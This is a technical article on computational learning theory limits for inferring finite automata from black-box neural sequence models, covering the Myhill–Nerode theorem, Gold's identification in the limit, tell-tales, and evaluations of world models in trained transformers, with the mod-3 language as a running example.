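# Computational learning theory limits on inferring automata from black-box sequence models

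## Finite automata, trained sequence models, and the ways to question a model

Automata inference means working out a finite machine from the strings it accepts, or from answers to questions about those strings. In 1957 Noam Chomsky and George Miller proposed guessing a loop in an unknown machine and then asking whether strings that go round the loop more often also belong to its language. Since the early 1990s researchers have applied the same kind of method to neural networks. A trained network that reads or writes sequences is a very large numerical program, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do with every input. If a machine with a handful of states behaves the same way, a person can read that machine instead. The theorems about when this works come from computational learning theory, which studies what an algorithm can learn, from which data and with what resources.

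### Strings, languages and the mod-3 machine

An alphabet Σ is a finite set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from Σ, and the sequence with no symbols is the empty string, written λ. A language is any set of strings over Σ, whether or not the strings mean anything.

The running example is the mod-3 language, which contains exactly the strings over {0, 1} in which the number of 1s is divisible by three. So λ, 000, 111 and 10110 are in it, while 1 and 0110 are not.

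A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. It reads a string from left to right, one symbol at a time, and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. For the mod-3 language, three states are enough:

| State | Number of 1s so far, modulo 3 | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
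|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | 0 | q0 | q1 | yes |
| q1 | 1 | q1 | q2 | no |
| q2 | 2 | q2 | q0 | no |

On 10110 the machine goes from q0 to q1, stays there on the 0, moves to q2 and then back to q0 on the next two 1s, and stays there on the last 0, so it accepts. Its only memory is its current state, which doesn't record the length of the string or the positions of the 1s.

No two-state DFA can recognize the mod-3 language. Such a machine would have to send two of the strings λ, 1 and 11 to the same state, and would then accept both or reject both after any shared ending, including the empty one. But λ is in the language and the other two are not, and adding a 1 puts 11 in the language but not 1. The state count n of the language, which is the number of states in its smallest DFA, is therefore 3. The Myhill–Nerode theorem generalizes this argument about endings into an account of what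 a state is.

A language is regular if some DFA recognises it exactly. The standard example of a non-regular language is the set of strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Suppose a DFA with n states recognised this language. Among the n + 1 strings of one to n + 1 a's, two of different lengths i and j must lead to the same state, because there are only n states. If i b's are then appended to each, the DFA must accept both or reject both. But only the string with i a's is in the language, so no such DFA exists.

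Capping the number of a's at a thousand makes the language finite, and every finite language is regular. The automaton for it still has to count to a thousand, so its size grows with the cap. Knowing that a language is regular is therefore little help to someone who wants to read the automaton, unless the automaton is also small.

### How a network defines a language

A classifier's language is simply the set of strings it accepts. A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps a vector of numbers, its state vector, and updates it after each symbol; a last component maps the final vector to accept or reject. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, call this combination an RNN-acceptor and point out that it is already a deterministic state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states. A transformer, the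 architecture behind current large language models, has no single running vector of this kind, but the definition of its language still applies because it needs only the accept-or-reject decision on the whole string. If the raw output is a score between 0 and 1, someone has to choose a threshold, and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 can define different languages.

A language model does not accept or reject strings. After every prefix, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, including a special end symbol. The usual output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so defining the model's language as all strings with nonzero probability would include every string. A more useful definition depends on the sampling rule. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely next symbols, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely symbols whose probabilities add up to at least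 p. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) defines the truncated support as the set of strings the model can generate under such a rule. A string is in this set if and only if the rule keeps each of its symbols after the prefix before it and keeps the end symbol after the whole string.

Suppose a model trained on mod-3 strings gives the following probabilities:

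| After the prefix | 0 | 1 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 111 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The model's language depends on p even when the weights stay the same. With p = 0.9, the rule correctly drops the end symbol after 11 and keeps it after 111. With p = 0.995, it keeps the end symbol after 11, so the language wrongly includes 11. With p = 0.7, it drops the end symbol even after 111. If it did so at every prefix where the model should be able to stop, the language would be empty.

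The language of a real model is likewise defined only once the prompt, the permitted symbols and the sampling rule are fixed. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, prompted GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for a real number in the interval from 0 up to 1. They allowed only strings of the form "0." plus digits and kept the 200 most likely tokens at each step. Under ordinary sampling, the language contained five strings, 0.1 to 0.5, and about 43% of the probability went to dead ends, prefixes after which no permitted symbol remained. When they always took the most likely token, the language contained only 0.5.

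### What the automaton is for

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), which works with automata that carry numerical weights, lists three uses: verifying safety and correctness, explaining behaviour on sequences, and studying proprietary models whose parameters are inaccessible.

Extracting a DFA from a model helps with verification because DFAs are easy to analyze. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two DFAs accept the same language, and Marzouk (2020) notes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that this is one reason engineers use them so widely in model checking. The same method can find errors by running the extracted DFA and the correct DFA in parallel on the same input and searching for a reachable pair of states where one accepts and the other rejects. Any path to such a pair gives a string on which the two DFAs disagree.

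Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade extracted an automaton from a transformer trained on Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s. A thousand strings sampled from the model contained no mistakes, but the automaton had 26 states instead of the two that Parity needs. Extraction from a thousand generated strings took under ten seconds, and the automaton then yielded about a thousand wrong strings within 16 seconds. Sampling missed these errors because it shows only the symbols the model picked. The extraction also used the other symbols the model permitted at each step, and some of those led to strings outside Parity.

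### Kinds of access

What a learner can infer depends heavily on the queries it is allowed to make. The table lists kinds of access roughly from weakest to strongest, with the mod-3 language as the target.

| Access | What the learner gets | Mod-3 example | Does a user of a real model have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled strings | Strings the model generates | 0111, 000, 10110 | Yes, with any generative model |
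| Labelled strings | Strings from some source, each marked accepted or rejected | 101: rejected | Yes, by running a classifier on a collection of strings |
| Membership queries | The verdict on a string the learner picks | Is 1111 in the language? No | Yes for a classifier; for a language model, only if its next-symbol probabilities are visible |
| Next-symbol labels or probabilities | After every prefix, which symbols may follow and whether the string may stop | After 11: 0 or 1 may follow, stopping is not allowed | Yes with open weights; with a hosted model it depends on the provider |
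| Generation from a chosen prefix | A sampled completion of a prefix the learner picks | 11 becomes 1101 | Usually, with a language model; a classifier cannot do it |
| Equivalence queries | "Correct", or a counterexample to a proposed automaton | "Accept everything": counterexample 1 | No; only approximations |
| Open weights | All parameters and internal states | The state vector after each symbol | Only if the developer publishes them |

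The table's order is not strict. Full next-symbol probabilities already allow generation from any prefix, since the learner can draw one symbol at a time. Yes-or-no labels do not, because they show that some accepted ending exists but not which one. Open weights, at the bottom of the table, provide everything above them except the equivalence query. Weiss and colleagues had full access to their networks but approximated equivalence checking because they judged an exact check likely to be intractable.

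The membership query is the awkward one for language models. Given the probabilities, a user can answer it mechanically by checking that the sampling rule keeps each symbol of the string and then the end symbol. Without them, a user of a hosted chatbot could sample a thousand times and never see a particular string, yet the model might still be able to produce it.

### What counts as success, and about which language

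Learning theory uses four standards of success:

- Exact identification: the learner stops and outputs an automaton that agrees with the target on every string.
- Identification in the limit: the learner keeps guessing as examples arrive and, as Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2026), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, put it, all its guesses beyond some finite time are correct, though it need not know when that time has come.
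- PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct": with high probability, the output is wrong on only a small share of the strings drawn from a given distribution.
- Agnostic learning: the output is nearly as good as the best automaton in some class, with no assumption that any of them is exactly right.

Most of the positive results make two idealised assumptions. The target is a regular language recognised by an automaton with few states, and the teacher, meaning whatever answers the learner's questions, answers truthfully about that language. Whether a trained network satisfies these assumptions depends on whether the target is the network's own language or the intended one. The network's own language is the set of strings it accepts or can generate, while the intended language is the one its developers wanted it to learn.

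A trained network can differ from its target language even when it makes no errors on a test set. Weiss and colleagues trained an RNN to recognise simple email addresses, and it scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their extraction method soon found that it also wrongly accepted 25.net and 5x.nem. After 178 seconds the method proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. They suspected that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned.

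With the mod-3 language, the gap can grow quickly. Suppose a classifier is right on every string of up to 40 symbols and rejects everything longer. The language its developers intended needs three states, but the smallest DFA for the classifier needs 118, because it has to track the length as well as the remainder.

The two idealisations are therefore in tension. If the target is the network's own language, every answer from a deterministic network is true by definition, but nothing keeps the state count n small. For large language models the language may not even be regular, as Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade acknowledge. If the target is the intended language, n may be 3, but some answers are false. These errors are persistent, since the same weights return the same wrong answer however often the learner repeats the question, so a majority vote over repeats does not help. Chen, Trivedi and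 Velasquez (2026) take this second approach in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, treating large language models as teachers prone to hallucination and inconsistency.

A guarantee can concern either language, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. Weiss and colleagues prove that every state in their final automaton is justified by some concrete input to the network, which is a guarantee about the network's own language. This is the kind of guarantee someone needs when deciding whether to deploy the email filter, but it gives no assurance to someone who hopes to learn from the network what a valid email address looks like.

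## The Myhill–Nerode theorem: what a state is

The mod-3 language needs three states because some endings separate λ, 1 and 11 from one another. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that the smallest DFA for any regular language has exactly one state for each group of prefixes that no ending can separate. This defines a state using only the strings in the language, so it suits someone who can see which strings a model accepts but not how it works.

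### Endings and residual languages

For a language L, a distinguishing ending for two strings x and y is a string z such that exactly one of xz and yz is in L. The ending may be empty, so a string in L and a string outside L always have a distinguishing ending. The residual language of x is the set of strings z for which xz is in L. If x and y have the same residual language, no ending distinguishes them, and they belong to the same class.

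In the mod-3 language, the residual language of 1 is the set of strings whose number of 1s leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The prefixes 10, 0001 and 1111 have the same residual language. A prefix's residual language depends only on the remainder of its own number of 1s, so there are three residual languages and three classes.

The theorem's proof depends on the fact that if x and y belong to the same class, so do xa and ya for any symbol a. Otherwise some ending z would separate xa from ya, and then the ending az would separate x from y.

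### The theorem and its proof

A language is regular if and only if its prefixes fall into finitely many classes. The number of classes is then n, the number of states in the smallest DFA, which is unique apart from the names of its states. The proof outlined here follows Malkin's course handout *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications* (2024).

Suppose first that a DFA with k states recognises L. As in the argument against a two-state machine for mod-3, strings from different classes must lead to different states, so L has at most k classes.

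For the other direction, suppose there are finitely many classes and build a machine with one state for each. The start state is the class of λ, and the accepting states are the classes whose strings are in L. On symbol a, the machine moves from the class of x to the class of xa. This rule is unambiguous because if x and y are in the same class, so are xa and ya. After reading x, the machine is in the class of x, so it accepts exactly the strings in L. No DFA for L can have fewer states than there are classes, so this one is the smallest.

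The minimal DFA is unique up to renaming states, because any other DFA for L with the same number of states must have exactly one state per class. Its start state, accepting states and transitions must then match those of the machine above.

If a DFA for L has more than n states, two or more of them share a class. Merging these states leaves the language unchanged, and an algorithm can do all the merging in polynomial time (Har-Peled 2020, lecture slides). So anyone who has a DFA for L can compute n exactly.

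A small table of prefixes against endings shows the classes for the mod-3 language. Each cell records whether the prefix followed by the ending is in the language.

| Prefix | Ending λ | Ending 1 | Ending 11 | Class (1s modulo 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | no | no | 0 |
| 1 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 11 | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 0 | yes | no | no | 0 |
| 10 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 111 | yes | no | no | 0 |

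The λ column alone sorts the prefixes into two groups. Adding the column for 1 separates the prefix 1 from the prefix 11, and the column for 11 separates nothing further.

A language with a short description can still have many classes. Malkin gives the example of binary strings whose k-th symbol from the end is a 1. For k = 10, any two different ten-symbol strings differ at some position i, and appending i − 1 zeros to both makes that position the tenth from the end. The 1,024 ten-symbol strings therefore all belong to different classes, so the smallest DFA has 1,024 states. Even if a model learned this rule perfectly, a DFA extracted from it would be too large for a person to read.

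### Infinitely many classes

The language of strings with as many a's as b's, in any order, is not regular. Whether an ending completes a prefix depends only on the prefix's surplus, the number of a's minus the number of b's. The prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on have surpluses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an ending of i b's completes only the one with surplus i. Each integer surplus gives its own class, so there are infinitely many classes. The mod-3 language also requires counting, but the count returns to zero at three, so it has only finitely many classes.

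The previous section's language of a's followed by equally many b's is not regular either, but if it is limited to at most a thousand a's, it has exactly 2,002 classes. Prefixes of zero to a thousand a's form 1,001 classes, one for each length. Once the b's have begun, there is one class for each possible number of b's still missing, from 999 down to zero, which adds 1,000. The last class contains every prefix that no ending can turn into a string in the language.

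### What a finite table can prove

A learner who can ask membership queries about a black box can fill in a table like the one above. If two rows differ in any column, that column's ending distinguishes the two prefixes, so they belong to different classes. No later answer can change this, as long as all the answers are true of a fixed language. A table with k different rows therefore proves that n is at least k. Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns a DFA by asking questions, builds its automaton from such a table, and Bhattamishra and colleagues rely on the same bound in their extension of L* to language models.

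Two identical rows prove much less, since an ending the learner hasn't tried may still separate the prefixes. The classifier from the previous section is right about the mod-3 language up to 40 symbols and rejects everything longer. After the prefixes λ and 111, it produces the same output on every ending of up to 37 symbols. An ending of 38 zeros separates them, because the classifier accepts a string of 38 zeros but rejects the 41 symbols of 111 followed by 38 zeros. As long as no string in the learner's table exceeds 40 symbols, the table has at most three different rows, although the true state count is 118.

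A finite table covers only finitely many strings, and regular languages that match it on all of them can need arbitrarily many states. So a table can give a lower bound on the number of states n, but never an upper bound. It also can't show whether the language is regular, since both regular and non-regular languages can match it.

If the learner knows that the state count n is at most N, endings of up to N − 2 symbols are enough to separate all the states of the smallest DFA. Two states belong to the same group if no ending of a given length or shorter separates them. The empty ending gives two groups, unless the language is trivial. If allowing endings one symbol longer splits no group, longer endings will not split one either. Each extra symbol must therefore add at least one group until the splitting stops, and there can be at most N groups. For N = 3, the learner needs only the endings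 λ, 0 and 1. For N = 118, this method requires all binary endings of up to 116 symbols, about 1.7 × 10^35 of them. The bound makes the task finite but not practical, and the learner must get the bound from a source other than the table.

### A test for trained models

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues used the theorem to test whether a trained model has learned the rules of its domain. They assumed the domain is a DFA whose symbols are moves and whose language is the set of legal move sequences. A model that has learned the rules should allow the same set of endings after two prefixes that lead to the same state, and different sets after prefixes that lead to different states.

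The usual test is whether the model's most likely next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues proved that a model has recovered the whole language if the next moves it permits are exactly right after every legal prefix. But a model can be nearly right and have learned very little. In their example, two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a model that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of one seventh still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. Only continuations long enough to fill a column show that the model doesn't track the board.

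They therefore scored models on whole endings and counted an ending as accepted if the model gave each of its symbols a probability above 0.01.

- **Compression:** Two prefixes lead to the same state. The researchers sampled 30 endings from the model after one prefix and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. One disagreement meant a score of zero for that pair.
- **Distinction:** Two prefixes lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing endings that also distinguish the prefixes for the model. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing endings that are genuine.

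The main task was navigation in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The state is the current intersection together with the destination, giving about 21 million states. The team trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on shortest paths, shortest paths disturbed by simulated traffic, and random walks. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic ones.

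| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The random-walk model almost always distinguished prefixes that lead to different states, but in half the cases it also distinguished prefixes that lead to the same state. A distinction error merges two of the theorem's equivalence classes, and a compression error splits one. The random-walk model mostly splits classes, so a DFA for its own language would probably need more states than the real map has.

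As with the table of answers, one bad ending proves a compression failure, but 30 good ones don't rule out a failure. Vafa and colleagues therefore describe sampling as giving an upper bound on performance. When they raised the number of samples from 10 to 30, the shortest-path model's compression score fell from 0.14 to 0.10. The score also depends on the length of the endings. With single-symbol endings, the random-walk model scored 100%.

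Models with low scores were also more fragile. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal move the model ranked lowest, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still completed 51% of its routes with a 75% chance of replacement.

They also gave large language models three-person seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The test used prompting without access to token probabilities, and the models are now old.

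The acceptance threshold affects both the model's language and its scores. With a threshold of 0.1, the random-walk model's compression score dropped to 0.16. At one in a million it rose to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because almost everything counted as accepted. The most favourable threshold was one in ten thousand, which gave 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for distinction recall. No threshold made the model match the map, but the headline figure of 0.50 comes from just one of them.

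### What later work found

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same random walks for six epochs, because performance had not converged after the single epoch used in 2024. An ordinary transformer reached a compression score of 0.65, and one also trained to predict its own next internal state reached 0.71. Too little training probably explains some of the 2024 shortfall, though even the best model scored well below 1.

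*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and reached a different diagnosis. The taxi's current intersection could be read from that activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Editing the activity to indicate another intersection changed the model's next move accordingly. The model had a map and used it, but the signal for the current position sometimes weakened, and the model lost track of where the taxi was.

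Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of prefixes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the network had located both prefixes at the correct shared intersection. The failures came later, when the ending took the taxi into situations that were rare in training. When they kept the prefixes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which lengthened the endings, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

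This undercuts the conclusion that the model has an incoherent internal map. The conclusion about the model's language still holds, because classes depend only on which endings the model accepts, not on where in the network an error begins. If the model accepts an ending after one prefix and rejects it after another, the two prefixes are in different classes, however accurately the network has located them. This is a problem for black-box inference, since an exact automaton for the model's language would need extra states to reproduce these errors.

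*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and three co-authors, repeatedly fits a model to small synthetic datasets and checks whether the functions it learns respect the states of a proposed world. According to Beckmann and colleagues' summary, sequence models tend to group together states that permit the same next moves, which amounts to sorting prefixes by endings of length one. The taxi model's internal representations of intersections also cluster by legal next move, into 104 groups, though individual intersections remain distinguishable within a group.

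Training can also push a model to merge states that should stay distinct. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which the training data contain only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. Training a model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the move A→D, which never occurs in the data. Both routes end at E, so the training signal drew them together, even though A and B are different states, since only A can be followed by C, E.

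Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to the acceptance threshold as ad hoc and avoid it. They call a model sound if the move it picks is legal after every legal sequence, and they look for a legal sequence that makes it pick an illegal one. In chess, their strongest attacker plays White and always chooses the legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely. A model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this attacker, but in only 17% when White played the model's own top-ranked moves. None of the 24 models was sound. The method also works when the domain isn't a DFA. But a sound model could still leave out most legal games by always following a few safe lines, and soundness doesn't show which classes a model merges or splits.

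### When the model's language is not regular

The theorem applies to any language, so the language accepted by a deterministic network with a fixed acceptance rule has equivalence classes of prefixes. If that language is not regular, it has infinitely many classes. A learner that chooses prefixes and endings well can then keep adding distinct rows to its table indefinitely, but at every point the table could also have come from a very large regular language.

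If a model's language has infinitely many Myhill–Nerode classes, any DFA offered as a summary of it must misclassify some string. The DFA has finitely many states, so it sends two prefixes from different classes to the same state. Some ending turns one prefix into a string the model accepts and the other into a string it rejects. The DFA gives both strings the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them.

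How soon the disagreement appears depends on the DFA. For the language of strings with as many a's as b's, a 22-state machine can track surpluses of a's from −10 to 10 and reject any string that goes outside that range. It classifies every string of up to 21 symbols correctly and first errs at 22, for example by rejecting eleven a's followed by eleven b's. Each additional pair of states postpones the first mistake by two symbols. Whether a mistake matters depends on how often such strings occur, so a guarantee for a non-regular model must specify a maximum length or a distribution of strings.

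## Identification in the limit: what example strings can settle

A finite set of strings, each labeled as in or out of a language, can show that an automaton for the language needs at least k states, but never that k states are enough. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could determine from an endless sequence of examples. The answer depends on whether the examples include strings labeled as outside the language.

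### Gold's model

The learner and the teacher both know a class of candidate languages, for instance all regular languages over {0, 1}. The teacher picks one of them as the target and presents an endless sequence of examples. After each example the learner makes a guess, which for regular languages can be a DFA. It succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct guess and never changes it afterward. Nobody tells it whether a guess is right.

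A class of languages is identifiable in the limit if a single learner succeeds for every target in the class and every permitted sequence of examples. The definition has to concern a class because any single language is trivial to learn. For example, a learner that always outputs the three-state machine for the mod-3 language succeeds on that language without using the examples.

Gold distinguished two kinds of sequence. A *text* contains every string in the target at least once and no others, in any order and with any repetitions. An *informant* contains every string over the alphabet, each labeled by whether it is in the target. A text for the mod-3 language might begin 111, λ, 0, 111, 10110, and an informant might begin λ yes, 0 yes, 1 no, 00 yes.

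### Why positive examples are not enough

Gold proved that no learner can identify from text a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. For any learner that identifies every finite language, the proof constructs a text for the infinite language on which the learner changes its hypothesis infinitely often.

1. Present w1 over and over. This is a text for the language {w1}, which is in the class, so a successful learner must at some point guess {w1}.
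2. As soon as it does, present w2 and then alternate between w1 and w2. If this continued forever, the whole sequence would be a text for {w1, w2}, so the learner must at some point guess {w1, w2}.
3. Then add w3, cycle through all three strings until the learner guesses {w1, w2, w3}, and carry on in the same way.

If the learner fails to make the expected guess, the sequence stays at that stage and the learner has failed on a finite language. Otherwise the stages never end, and the sequence is a text for L because every string of L appears. But the learner has then guessed infinitely many finite languages, all of them wrong. The argument puts no limit on the learner's memory or computing time, so more of either would not help.

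Every finite language is regular, and so are many infinite ones, such as 1*, the set of all strings without a 0. Therefore, no learner can identify the regular languages from text.

A learner that sees only strings from the target language can overgeneralise. Suppose the only candidates are 1* and the set of all binary strings, and the target is 1*. A learner that starts with the larger set will never see a string that refutes it, because every string in 1* is also a binary string. A learner that starts with 1* and switches at the first 0 identifies either language. This caution fails for the regular languages as a whole, because the most cautious guess is always the finite set of strings seen so far, and a learner that sticks to it never arrives at 1*.

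Even with only two candidate languages, no fixed number of example strings is enough to identify the correct one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) illustrate this in *Language Generation in the Limit* with the set of even-length strings and the set of all strings. The teacher can present any number of even-length strings before the first odd-length one, or never present an odd-length one.

### Why labelled examples are enough

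With an informant, the regular languages become identifiable, and so does any other class whose members the learner can list and check strings against. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the short proof. For DFAs, the learner lists all machines in order of size and always guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. Let D be the first correct machine on the list. Only finitely many machines come before D, and each is wrong about some string. The informant eventually presents those strings, which rules out all the earlier machines. No label ever contradicts D, so the learner guesses D from then on.

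Suppose the informant presents the mod-3 language in order of length. The one-state machine that accepts everything is consistent with λ and 0 but wrongly accepts 1. After the seventh string, 11, the only two-state machine left is the one for 0*, the strings without a 1. The fifteenth string, 111, eliminates it. Two three-state machines remain, which differ only in where they go from state q2 on a 0. The 29th string, 1101, eliminates the wrong one, and the learner never changes its guess again.

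The learner cannot confirm this, however. The earlier classifier is right about the mod-3 language up to 40 symbols and rejects everything longer. An informant for it gives the same labels as one for the mod-3 language on the first 2^41 − 1 strings, about 2.2 trillion. The learner holds the three-state machine throughout. The next string, 41 zeros, is labeled "no", and the learner must eventually move to a machine with 118 states.

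Anyone who can run a classifier on chosen inputs can produce an informant by running it on every string in order of length. But if the target is the intended language, a single persistent error invalidates the proof. For example, if a network trained on mod-3 wrongly rejects 1101, that label permanently eliminates the three-state machine. The learner then converges on the network's language, including the error, provided that language is regular.

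### Samples from a language model

A user who can only draw samples from a language model gets no labels. Every sample belongs to the model's truncated support, and no sample ever shows that some other string is outside it. If the draws are independent, every string in the truncated support eventually appears with probability one, so the samples form a text. (If the model also reveals next-symbol labels, positive examples become sufficient.)

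If a model generates 1* and stops with probability one half at each step, the longest string in a thousand samples will have around ten 1s. Those samples fit 1*, the set of all binary strings, and the set of strings of at most twenty 1s, which needs 22 states. More samples would eventually rule out the third language, because a string with more than twenty 1s turns up about once in two million samples, but they would never rule out the second, because the model never generates a 0.

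Real systems usually cap the length of their output, which makes the language finite. Gold showed that the class of all finite languages is identifiable from text by guessing the set of strings seen so far. For the mod-3 language with a cap of 40 symbols, that learner has to see about 733 billion strings before its guess is right, and the guess is a list of all those strings.

### Tell-tales and smaller classes

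In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that a class of languages is identifiable from text if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale and some procedure can list the strings of each tell-tale. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set T of its strings such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L.

A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set T of strings in L such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. If the learner guesses L only after seeing all of T, the target can't be a proper subset of L, because it contains T. If the guess is wrong, the target must contain a string outside L, and the text will eventually present it. Without a tell-tale, every finite set of examples from L also fits a proper subset of L in the class, and a teacher can exploit this as in Gold's proof. In the class of all regular languages, 1* has no tell-tale,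 because any finite set of its strings is itself a smaller regular language.

A learner that knows an upper bound N on the state count can identify the language in the limit from positive examples, because there are finitely many DFAs with at most N states over a fixed alphabet, and every finite class of languages has tell-tales. For the mod-3 language among languages with at most three states, five strings are enough: λ, 0, 111, 1011 and 1101. Any language that contains these five, lies inside the mod-3 language and needs at most three states must be the mod-3 language itself.

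- The prefixes λ, 1 and 11 must lead to three different states. Only λ is in the language, and the ending 11 completes 1 but not 11.
- Since 0 and 111 are in the language, both must lead back to the only accepting state.
- The ending 11 completes 10, so 10 must lead to the same state as 1. The ending 1 completes 110, so 110 must lead to the same state as 11.

That fixes every transition, and the result is the mod-3 machine.

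The bound on the number of states has to come from outside the data, and a wrong bound can cause errors that more samples won't correct. Suppose a learner assumes at most three states and draws samples from a generator that produces exactly the mod-3 strings of up to 40 symbols. The learner will settle on the mod-3 machine, which wrongly accepts every longer mod-3 string, and no sample will contradict it.

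Another option is to restrict the shape of the machine. In 1982 Angluin gave an algorithm for reversible languages, whose DFAs have a single accepting state and remain deterministic when every transition is reversed. The mod-3 machine qualifies, since a 0 leaves every state unchanged and a 1 cycles through the three states. The algorithm builds a tree of all the prefixes of the sample, merges all the accepting states, and then merges any two states that would break determinism in either direction. On the five strings above, the prefixes 11, 101 and 110 all reach the accepting state on a 1, so they merge. The prefixes 1 and 10 then both reach this merged state on a 1, so they merge too, leaving the mod-3 machine.

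The algorithm assumes that the target language is reversible, but nothing about training a network ensures this. It generalises in the same way when the assumption is false. From the two strings λ and 1, it infers 1*. If a network generates only those two strings, that answer is wrong, and more examples from the network will never correct it.

### Samples with known probabilities

Gold's teacher can present the strings in the worst possible order, while samples from a model arrive at random. Angluin showed in a 1988 report, *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples*, that randomness alone doesn't help. Suppose the samples are drawn independently from a distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the strings of the target. If a class isn't identifiable from text, then for every learner there is some target and distribution on which it has at least a one-in-three chance of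 never settling on the right answer. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened this by showing that, with the same probability, the learner's guesses are wrong infinitely often. The result holds even if a program can compute the distribution.

Samples from a distribution can resemble Gold's text if the distribution gives w1 nearly all the probability, w2 far less, w3 far less than w2, and so on. If each string is rare enough compared with the one before it, the learner will probably guess the finite language seen so far before the next string appears.

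*Learning from Random Text* (Rossmanith, 1999) contrasts two settings. If the stochastic model is fixed before the learner is chosen, every language whose strings a program can list becomes identifiable, which is far more than Gold's model allows. The other setting requires the learner to succeed under every stochastic model.

*Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) showed that a learner can succeed with probability one without knowing the exact probabilities, provided it can compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each candidate language. The bound lets the learner treat a string's absence as evidence against a language. Suppose the learner knows that if the target were all binary strings, the string 0 would have a probability of at least 1%. The chance of a thousand samples without it would then be at most about 0.00004, so a learner that sees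 no 0 in a thousand samples can reasonably drop that candidate. It might still be wrong, but if it requires stronger evidence as the samples accumulate, it will with probability one make only finitely many such mistakes.

For a trained language model, this amounts to three assumptions:

- **Independent draws from one distribution.** This holds if the weights, the prompt and the sampling rule stay the same. It fails if a provider updates a hosted model partway through.
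- **Positive probability for exactly the strings of the language.** This is true by definition if the target is the truncated support.
- **A known lower bound for every string in every candidate language.** This depends on the sampling rule.

Top-k sampling gives no such bound, because the second of the k symbols it keeps could have a probability of one in a trillion. Top-p sampling does, as an example with p = 0.9 and a binary alphabet plus the end symbol shows. Whenever the rule adds a symbol, the probabilities of those already kept total less than 0.9, so more than 0.1 remains for at most three symbols. The rule adds the likeliest of these, which has a probability above 1/30. Every string of ℓ symbols in the truncated support therefore has a probability of at least (1/30)^(ℓ+1).

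If the truncated support under top-p sampling is regular, plain samples identify it in the limit with probability one, but convergence can be very slow. If 0 were in the language, each sample would produce it with probability at least 1 in 900, so about 4,200 samples would miss it less than 1% of the time. The lower bound is 1 in 24 million for 1101 and about 1 in 10^62 for a string of 41 zeros. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens instead of two symbols, the lower bound on each token's probability falls to about one in a million.

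A learner can also try to identify the distribution itself. *Identification of Probabilities of Languages* (Vitányi and Chater, 2012) gave a procedure meant to do this almost surely for computable distributions with a finite mean. Later work showed that no single computable learner can succeed for every computable distribution, even for tosses of a biased coin, so the learner needs a prepared list of candidates. All weight settings of a fixed architecture, stored at finite precision, would form such a list. But the learner would then output another network, which is no easier to read than the original.

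### What convergence leaves out

Gold's criterion allows any finite number of wrong guesses. A learner cannot determine whether its current guess is correct, because any finite set of labelled strings also fits other regular languages.

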